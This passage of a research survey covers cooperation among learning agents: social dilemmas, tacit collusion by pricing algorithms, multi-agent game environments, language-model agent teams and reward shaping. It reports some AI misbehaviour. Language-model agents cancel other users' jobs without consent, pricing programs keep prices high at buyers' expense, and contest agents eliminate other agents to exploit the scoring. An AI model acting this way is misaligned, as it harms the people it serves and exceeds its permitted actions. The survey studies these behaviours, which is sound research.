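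This proof relies heavily on the shared table, which makes both agents switch in the same round. In the donation game, if only one agent began cooperating after mutual defection, it would earn −1 instead of 2. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperate most of the time. These learners move between several policies but mostly play win-stay lose-shift.

Tit-for-tat can emerge as an intermediate stage if agents choose between whole policies instead of single actions. Geng and colleagues gave a population of actor-critic learners 100 policies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperated or defected. The population first favoured always defecting, then tit-for-tat, and then a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a policy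 that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

### Reputation, changing environments and group size

Reciprocity can work even if the same agents rarely meet again. In another model by Geng and colleagues, agents with a good reputation are those that cooperated in their last encounter. An agent sees its co-player's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperating only with agents that appear to be in good standing is stable if

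γq > c/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, agents have to see reputations at least 37% of the time. The agents had less to learn here than in the repeated game, because the model made them defect against anyone with a bad reputation. (Other experiments reward agents for seeking a good reputation.)

The environment itself can also punish defection. Suppose that cooperating brings a co-player b_A in a productive state and only b_B in a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Agents can then learn to cooperate in both states, without remembering what anyone did, if

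γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

For b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Cooperating only in the productive state has a lower threshold, c/b_A = 1/5, but is fragile for the same reason as grim trigger.

In a public goods game, agents pay into a pool, which the game multiplies by a factor *r* and divides equally among the *k* members of the group. Larger groups dilute each agent's influence on the shared environment. If defection can degrade the environment and only unanimous cooperation restores it, then cooperating in both states is stable for

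k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

This formula applies when γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. For r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is about 4.4, so only groups of four or fewer can sustain cooperation. In simulations with these values, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

### Who meets whom

Most of these calculations assume that agents either have one fixed partner or can meet anyone in the population. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on networks where they could meet only their neighbours. Each agent trained its own neural network by Q-learning and saw only its current opponent's last action. Denser networks led to more defection. When each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

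Son and colleagues compare a large neighbourhood to a low discount factor (γ). An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same policy several times in a row, so it gains less from cooperating with an opponent that would reciprocate. In their game the benefit was five times the cost, and cooperating with a tit-for-tat player no longer benefits the agent when γ falls to 0.2. This threshold is the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, which Geng and colleagues also derive.

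Mutual defection also varied with the distance between agents, not only with their number of neighbours. In one type of network, agents had four links on average in every run, but the typical distance between them differed. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when that distance exceeded 3.5 steps, and rose above 90% in some networks where it was under three. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when fewer steps separate the agents, though they did not test this separately.

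Geng and colleagues also found that agents learned to cooperate sooner in sparser networks, but they give a different reason. Agents with fewer neighbours collect fewer interactions between updates, and these smaller batches make it easier to escape defection. The two explanations are compatible, and the two groups studied different games.

More information about opponents does not always increase cooperation. In another experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners, which can help cooperators find one another. When agents saw both an opponent's identity and its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. A defector only had to learn to exploit the partner it had chosen, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against every agent that chose it. When agents could see an opponent's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and revealing identities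 no longer made a significant difference.

### Pricing algorithms

Sellers in the same market also face a social dilemma. They earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Buyers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), people began to worry around 2015 that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

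Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two independent Q-learners that could not communicate repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each remembered both prices from the previous period and had a discount factor of 0.95. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three or four sellers, the profit gain was smaller but still substantial.

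Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. High prices also depended on patience and memory, as they would if the threat of punishment sustained them. When the programs were less patient (γ = 0.35), the profit gain was only 16%, and rounding to the available prices could explain up to 12 points of that. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory. Learning was slow, taking about 850,000 periods on average at one typical setting.

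There is also evidence from real markets. In its review of earlier work, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in local German petrol markets with only two sellers, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern fits collusion, but it does not show whether the programs punish undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question the punishment explanation even for the simulated market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in it, then stopped the learning and examined their policies. Prices were again high, and a price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the rival also cut its price when the experimenters forced a learner to raise its own. Win-stay lose-shift also responds to any mismatch, whichever agent caused it, so this result does not rule out deterrence.

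Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's other tests are harder to reconcile with deterrence. They calculated the best possible response to each program's policy and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its policy. When they matched programs with an opponent that played grim trigger and started at a high price, 77% undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good.

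Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller losses, averaging 0.2% at one setting, with about half of the pairs in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the results differ mainly because they considered whole plans for undercutting, while the earlier check covered single departures. Training also mattered somewhat. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study, the possible gain was 10.4%.

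Most of these pairs would therefore fail Geng and colleagues' test. Their high prices look more like the false cooperation of the one-shot game, because the programs stopped exploring before they found the more profitable alternatives. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can produce high prices without any learned threat of punishment.

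Learners can still develop real deterrence. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned collusive policies that were best responses to each other. They did so much faster than Q-learners, but only in some runs. According to the paper, heavy exploration delays collusion because a rival that sets prices at random cannot punish price cuts, so an algorithm gains nothing by keeping its own price high.

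Buyers pay too much whether or not the programs deter undercutting, but the difference matters for remedies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each program had adapted to one partner and had no general policy for colluding. But breaking up pairs may help only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues let re-paired programs keep learning, the programs' profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

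## The simulated environments used to study cooperation

In the games described so far, an agent cooperates by picking a single action, which takes no skill. Sharing a fishery or letting someone pass in a narrow corridor takes a sequence of well-timed actions, which an agent has to learn while it is still finding out whether cooperating benefits it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that payoff tables leave out this difficulty, and that it can affect whether agents cooperate. Games that unfold in space and time also let agents cooperate to different degrees and react to what a co-player is starting to do, whereas a payoff table makes cooperation all or nothing and has both agents commit at the same moment.

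### Defining a sequential social dilemma

The definition starts with a two-player Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting. Take a policy π_C from the first set and π_D from the second. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted return of an agent that follows π, from a given starting state, while its co-player follows π′. Four such returns take the place of the payoffs in a table:

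R = V(π_C, π_C)

S = V(π_C, π_D)

T = V(π_D, π_C)

P = V(π_D, π_D)

A game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one state, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and also T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). Here R is each player's return when both cooperate, P is each player's return when both defect, and S and T are the returns to a lone cooperator and a lone defector. These are the usual inequalities for a social dilemma, but each return covers a whole stretch of play. Researchers can rarely calculate these returns, so they train cooperative and defecting policies, pair them up and average the results.

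Leibo and colleagues classify policies by scoring each one on a relevant behaviour, such as how often it attacks. Policies that score below one threshold count as cooperating, those above a higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes a version of Coins, a simple environment in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid where coins in two colours appear, one colour for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The pair does best when each agent takes only its own colour. If both take every coin they can, about half the coins they pick up are the wrong colour, and each of those lowers the pair's total by 1, which cancels the gains from the rest.

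Agents trained on their own rewards learned to take every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards took only their own coins. The values in the following table are inferred from the scores that Lerer and Peysakhovich report for pairings of these policies.

| | Own colour only | Every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Own colour only** | 68, 68 | −56, 109 |
| **Every coin** | 109, −56 | 2, 2 |

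Coins is a prisoner's dilemma that isolates the temptation to exploit a co-player, because moving around the grid is easy and cooperating requires no joint plan. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents need memory to reciprocate, since the current board does not show who took which coins earlier.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games to study how learners behave when cooperating and defecting take different amounts of skill. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. The shooter earns nothing directly from the hits but can collect apples alone while the other agent is gone. The researchers measure defection by how often an agent fires while both are in play.

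In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, each wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are in range. The rationale is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Here the measure of defection is the share of captures that a wolf makes alone.

The agents were independent Q-learners with small neural networks. In Gathering, they trained for 40 million steps and fired more when apples took longer to grow back and when a hit removed the co-player for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted in pairs more often when the joint-capture bonus or radius was larger. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

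To check that Gathering and Wolfpack were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues took policies from the settings that had produced the most and the least aggression and matched them against each other. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent did better when both were aggressive than when it was the only peaceful one, because two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out and each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, greed is the only motive to defect.

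Next they varied the agents themselves. A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, increased defection in both games. This is the reverse of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only patient agents have reason to reciprocate. In Gathering, this is probably because aiming and firing takes time now and brings apples later, so only patient agents find it worthwhile. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents had no reason to fire.

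Agents that stored more past experience to learn from defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improved agents' dodging more than their aim in Gathering, and gave the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to shoot that player it has to track a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires each wolf to adjust to the other. Larger networks therefore helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

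The explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared only two network sizes, and the difficulty of each behaviour was inferred from the rules of the game. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on payoff tables. Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, so a model based on payoffs alone could not distinguish them or predict that more capable agents would fight more in one and cooperate more in the other.

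### Harvest and Cleanup

Dilemmas such as overfishing involve more than two parties. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extend the definition to *N* agents. Let C(ℓ) be the return to an agent that cooperates when ℓ of the others do, and D(ℓ) the return to an agent that defects in the same situation. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

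C(N − 1) > D(0)

C(N − 1) > C(0)

and if D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. With two agents, these conditions match the earlier ones, except that nothing corresponds to 2R > T + S. A plot of C and D against ℓ, known as a Schelling diagram, shows at a glance whether an agent gains by switching.

Harvest, which tests restraint, is a version of the apple orchard in which Perolat and colleagues saw independent learners empty the patches. In the five-agent version that Hughes and colleagues used, the chance of an apple appearing in an empty spot at each step depends on the number of apples within two squares: 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none.

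Perolat and colleagues also trained an agent alone in a small orchard, and it learned to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty of the task does not explain why groups failed. In a group, an agent that leaves an apple to preserve the patch benefits only if no other agent takes it. In another test, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam that temporarily removes others. It learned to guard a small territory and kept the apples there growing, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. When all agents could fire and walls made territories easier to defend, returns became more unequal. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

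Cleanup (also written Clean Up) is the river-cleaning game that Mohamed and colleagues used. It tests whether agents will work for the benefit of others, because cleaning earns no reward. Waste appears in the river on about half of all steps, and apples stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts just past that point, so agents have to clean before any apples grow. The apples grow in a separate field, where agents that never clean can pick them.

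In both games, defecting is the best choice over a short horizon and harms the group only later. Hughes and colleagues call such games intertemporal social dilemmas. These games are hard because several agents have to change their behaviour together, and each has to connect its actions with consequences that arrive much later. Hughes and colleagues confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean. Ordinary independent learners, trained with an actor-critic method on only their own rewards, did poorly as a group in both games.

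### Overcooked

Unlike Harvest and Cleanup, where agents have conflicting interests, Overcooked is a shared-reward game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a commercial video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it, which gives both of them a reward of 20. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out.

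Five kitchen layouts create different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they need to go around a shared circular corridor in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass items across a counter.

Agents trained by self-play learned to cook very well with copies of themselves, helped early in training by small rewards for intermediate steps such as placing an onion. When Carroll and colleagues paired them with a model trained on recorded human play, their scores dropped sharply. Some drop was unavoidable because the model was a weaker cook, but an agent trained with that same model as its partner scored much higher, so the partner's skill did not explain the whole drop.

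The self-play agents had learned conventions that their new partners did not share. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for soup while their partner filled the other. In the circular corridor, they kept moving in one direction and bumping into people until the people gave way. In a study with 60 human partners, self-play agents again did worse than agents trained with a model of human play, but the gap was smaller, possibly because people learned to work around them.

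Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that an agent that had to work in any kitchen might learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this idea. Agents trained with varied partners and in varied kitchens did better than existing methods when paired with models of human players in the original five layouts. (Researchers have built other games for experiments with human guidance, among them Space Cannons and a multi-stage prisoner's dilemma.)

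### Melting Pot

Testing agents only with their training partners would have hidden the problem in Overcooked. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of games for testing trained agents with other agents they have never met. The games have two to sixteen players and cover competition, shared rewards and social dilemmas, including Cleanup. Researchers can train agents in each game, called a substrate, for as long as they like. The unfamiliar agents added for the test are called the background population. A game combined with a particular background population is a scenario, and the first release had more than 80 scenarios.

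The agents do not learn during the test. Their score is their own average return, excluding the background agents' returns. In resident mode they are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode they are the minority and may have to fit in with a different convention. In universalisation mode every player is a copy of the same agent, so in Cleanup an agent that only picks apples would leave everyone with nothing.

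The rules penalise a fixed division of labour because each test draws its players independently from the trained population. A group of specialists playing Cleanup might therefore have no cleaner. Agents do better if they can watch the others and take whichever role is missing.

Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained on their own rewards. Hughes and colleagues had pointed to one reason, which is that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to the co-players they train with. These agents may also have had little practice with free riders, because every co-player in training was working towards the same total. A high total reward at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that agents will cooperate with co-players they haven't trained with.

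In 2023, a public contest used four of the games, including Cleanup and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents collect items before they meet. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted more than 100 teams. Twenty-three teams reached the final ranking, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight of these teams beat the best earlier baseline.

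The winning entry used hand-written rules. Its designers could watch it play, find a weakness and fix the rule that caused it, which worked well because the games are fairly easy for people to understand. Some of the other strong entries used learning methods, such as reward shaping or a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning.

High scores did not always reflect cooperation. Teams whose submitted agents earned high returns often left the background agents with low ones, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one recorded scenario, two submitted agents together eliminated the only background agent, then divided the territory between themselves. The scoring encouraged this because it counted only the submitted agents' returns. The two highest-ranked teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that a future contest should rank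 teams on each game separately and use several measures of welfare.

### Language-model agents with shared resources

Newer simulations use agents built on language models, which can read instructions, use software and send messages. These agents are already trained and usually do not update their policies during the simulation, so the experiments test how well existing agents cooperate. The earlier games also show how cooperation develops during learning.

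*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when each person sends their own agent to a shared workplace. It compares teams in which each person has a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. Only some of the teams can send messages. The paper measures practical results, such as whether a patient gets an appointment. Earlier work, such as GovSim on shared resources and CoopEval on ways to sustain cooperation, scored agents by game payoffs.

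The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models. In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their code merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to make room for each. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a specific request. Current models can handle any one person's request, so differences in the results mainly reflect coordination.

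The table shows results for two models when team members could communicate. For the computing budget and the code, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are percentages of urgent patients successfully booked, which required that the displaced patient also get a new appointment.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
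|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Merging code** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator honoured the user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not communicate did far worse in the computing budget environment, at 7% and 2%. In the clinic, however, they matched or beat the communicating teams for four of the five models. Agents there could still read shared patient notes, so messages added less.

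Many of these failures look more like poor coordination than selfishness. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases where the team failed to get the patient the appointment.

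Some behaviour resembled defection. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. But episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so a measure based on total value alone would have favoured agents that override other people's work.

Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each environment. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinators had achieved without those instructions. For group bookings, restricting checkout to a lead agent made little difference, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared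 with 46% when the experimenters reran them unchanged.

Sharing information can also lead identical agents to make the same choice when they need to split up. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. In one version, they learned that the first service, previously reported as having no capacity, had just completed a job. When all nine then chose it, the second service went unused. If each agent had chosen the first service with 81% probability, they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average, but completing eight required them to split up deliberately.

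Office software can also reproduce the donation game. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent has exactly enough computing capacity for its own six batches of tests, and another has twelve much smaller batches and no capacity. The first agent could clear the second's whole backlog by giving up one and a half of its own batches, so the second would complete eight batches for each one the first gave up. The instructions don't mention sharing or competing.

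### How far the results carry over

The contrast between Gathering and Wolfpack shows that a real situation's payoffs alone are not enough to draw firm conclusions about it. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* suggests that such models could help people understand and control the economy, traffic and environmental problems. To use them this way, researchers would also need to know how hard cooperation and exploitation each are to learn in the real setting.

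The rules also vary between versions of "Harvest", so its results can come from games with quite different incentives. In the original orchard, the beam only removed agents for a while, and agents without it depleted the apples more often. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, firing the beam instead takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

The simulated learners also lack many of the means people use to manage shared resources. Perolat and colleagues note that people bargain, seek consensus and appeal to officials, none of which their agents can do. The first version of Melting Pot left out games about communication. Even so, some broad patterns from the simulations also appear among people. Lobster fishers have divided their waters into territories, and people playing a similar resource game in the laboratory have also formed territories, much as the agent with the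 beam did in the orchard.

Language-model agents can communicate, but running enough experiments with them is harder. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that very little is known about how they behave in complex, real-world settings with many agents. Paliskara and colleagues used language models to help write their scenarios and to judge whether agents had consent or made things up, and they did not check those judgements against human ones. Running 74 of their scenarios once, with a single Opus 5 team in each, uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which they note most researchers cannot afford.

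## Changing each agent's reward to favour the group

A designer who controls the rewards can remove the reason to defect. Reward shaping means adding terms to an agent's reward to change what or how fast it learns. If the new rewards give all agents the same goal, the conflict of interest disappears, but the agents still have the coordination problems of a shared-reward game.

In an early experiment, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues moved two agents from competition to cooperation by changing only the reward for scoring (*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). The agents played Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each was an independent Q-learner with its own neural network and saw only the screen. An agent that missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the reward for getting the ball past the other agent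 from 1, as in ordinary Pong, down to −1, so that both agents received −1 whenever the ball went out.

| Reward for scoring | Hits per rally | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7.2 | 114 |
| **0.5** | 6.9 | 148 |
| **0** | 4.3 | 408 |
| **−0.5** | 6.2 | 433 |
| **−0.75** | 410 | 592 |
| **−1** | 655 | 393 |

Rallies were shortest when scoring brought no reward or penalty, and became very long only when the penalty for scoring was almost as large as the penalty for missing. At that point the agents sometimes kept the ball in play almost indefinitely by moving to the top edge and hitting it straight across. A paddle at the edge can stray in only one direction, so random exploration causes fewer misses there.

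The cooperative reward also had the side effect of teaching agents not to serve, since they could only lose points. Play usually resumed only when random exploration picked the serve. The 2017 journal version adds that agents developed more robust strategies when trained against another learner than when trained against a fixed program.

### Sharing rewards

Tampuu and colleagues gave the players a common interest that ordinary Pong lacks. Reward sharing is more limited because it only redistributes the rewards the game already gives. Splitting the rewards of ordinary Pong equally would give both agents 0 whatever they did. In a social dilemma, however, the agents can all gain by cooperating, so redistributing rewards can be enough to encourage cooperation.

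Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 keeps a share *s* of its reward and passes the rest to its co-player. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector keeps 5*s* and the cooperator, whose own reward is 0, receives the other 5(1 − *s*). The table shows the reward after sharing for the agent choosing the row.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
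|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| **Defect** | 5s | 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if *s* is below 3/5, and to a defector if *s* is below 4/5. Below 3/5, cooperating is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the co-player does. Between 3/5 and 4/5, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its co-player, as in the game of chicken, so one agent may end up exploiting the other.

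Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this threshold the game's self-interest level. It is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. A high level means that a little sharing is enough, and a low one means that the incentive to defect is strong. In the donation game, an agent bears a share *s* of the cost *c* and receives a share 1 − *s* of the benefit *b*, so cooperation is dominant if

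s < b/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the self-interest level is 3/4.

With *n* agents, each keeps a share *s* and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent *i* originally earns Rᵢ, it ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the group's average reward, which turns the game into a shared-reward game. In a dilemma where cooperation always raises the group's total, the self-interest level therefore cannot be lower than 1/n.

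Larger groups usually have to share more. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and creates a benefit of 3, divided equally among the others. The self-interest level is then 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. Willis and colleagues show that agents can share less if they direct their rewards to particular agents. In one of their three-player games, each agent's cooperation benefits only the next agent in a circle. Equal sharing again requires agents to give up two fifths of their rewards, but a quarter is enough if each agent gives only to the one whose choice affects it.

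This method assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent and that nobody can back out of the arrangement. A designer can ensure both in a simulation. (Agents can also pass on rewards by their own choice, or agree to contracts.)

### Estimating the self-interest level in larger games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use training to estimate the self-interest level of games such as Clean Up, because no one can calculate it directly. They start with one agent and add others until the game is full, so that the agents learn the basic skills first. They then lower *s* in steps, training further at each step, and look for the largest *s* at which the group does about as well as at the best setting. This is a demanding test because the agents start out self-interested and have to unlearn habits of defection.

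The table shows the average collective return of seven independent PPO agents in two Melting Pot games, over five runs.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| **0.33** | 295 | 3,646 |
| **0.29** | 540 | 4,173 |
| **0.25** | 510 | 4,613 |
| **0.22** | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level of Commons Harvest at between 0.29 and 0.33, and that of Clean Up at between 0.25 and 0.29. At the lower end of these ranges, an agent's own apple adds 2.5 times as much to its reward as another agent's apple in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. The estimates differ only because the test used a significance threshold of 0.1. In Clean Up, the result at 0.29 was worse than the best result with a p-value of 0.06, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would have given both games the same estimate.

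The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward that all agents share. Sharing rewards did not help the group. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones. PPO agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms because they failed to learn the benefit of green ones, which came much later.

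Sharing all rewards equally makes it harder to tell whose actions earned them, and in Melting Pot it often led to poorer results with unfamiliar co-players. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without lowering *s* in steps, the agents did best in both games at the estimated self-interest level, better than with a fully shared reward. They suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier to assign credit and discourages agents from being lazy. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward gathered less in total than one agent alone, so they would all have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way.

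### Prosocial agents

A designer can also leave the payments alone and change only the reward an agent learns from. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent's reward as

Uᵢ = (1 − w) Rᵢ + w Rⱼ

where *w* is the weight on the co-player's reward. A selfish agent has w = 0, and one with w = 1/2 values both rewards equally. With two agents, the formula matches reward sharing with s = 1 − w, except that no reward changes hands. A designer can therefore make one agent prosocial without controlling the other.

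In the stag hunt described earlier, a selfish agent should hunt the stag if its co-player does so more than half the time. A prosocial agent also counts the loss it would cause by leaving a co-player to hunt alone. The threshold becomes

p > (1 − w)/2

At w = 1/2, the agent should hunt the stag once its co-player does so a quarter of the time. If it starts hunting earlier, its selfish co-player soon has reason to join in. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player stag hunt, making one agent prosocial enough leads both to the better equilibrium under simple learning rules. In their simulations, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent also earned more, since both agents prefer the stag.

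One agent has less influence in larger groups. When five agents each played the stag hunt with their neighbours, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly improved the group's chances, but it made little difference when every agent was linked to every other. In another game, everyone's success depended on the agent that made the least effort, and coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

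The difficulty of the task also matters. In one grid game, a stag chased the nearest hunter, and both hunters had to step on it at the same time to catch it. A hunter that stepped on it alone lost points. Making one agent prosocial helped little in this game, because early in training the chased agent usually stumbled onto the stag while its partner was elsewhere. The prosocial agent therefore also learned to avoid the stag.

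In a social dilemma, selfish co-players can exploit a prosocial agent. Suppose an agent with w = 1/2 plays the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish one. If it cooperates while the other defects, its modified reward is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, compared with 1 if it also defects. It therefore keeps cooperating, and its own reward stays at 0. Further learning won't correct this, because the agent learns only from the modified reward, in which the other agent's gain outweighs its own loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that a co-player's rewards often have little to do with the agent's own actions, so adding them makes the agent's reward noisier and can slow learning.

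### Inequity aversion

Instead of adding up rewards, an agent can compare them. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which an agent loses reward both when it is behind the others and when it is ahead of them:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The weight α applies when the agent has less reward than another agent, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β applies when it has more, which they compare to guilt.

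In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator is ahead by 5, so its reward falls from 5 to 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, cooperating with a cooperator earns more than exploiting it. But cooperating with a defector now earns −5α instead of 0, which is still worse than defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Inequity aversion can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the agents still have to coordinate on the better outcome.

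In longer games, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that gradually fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. A single apple can keep an agent ahead for many steps, so even a small β can matter.

The two kinds of aversion helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with an aversion to being ahead found solutions in which two agents regularly cleaned the river. Cleaning makes apples grow for others, so it is the quickest way for these agents to reduce their penalty for being ahead. Aversion to being behind did not have this effect, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

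In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, but one agent in five with an aversion to being behind was enough to make harvesting sustainable. That agent fined others that took too many apples, but the fines used up much of what the group earned.

In both games, the benefits of the extra reward disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. A penalty for inequality arrives as soon as one agent pulls ahead, long before the apples run out, so it changes the incentives and also makes the harm easier to learn from.

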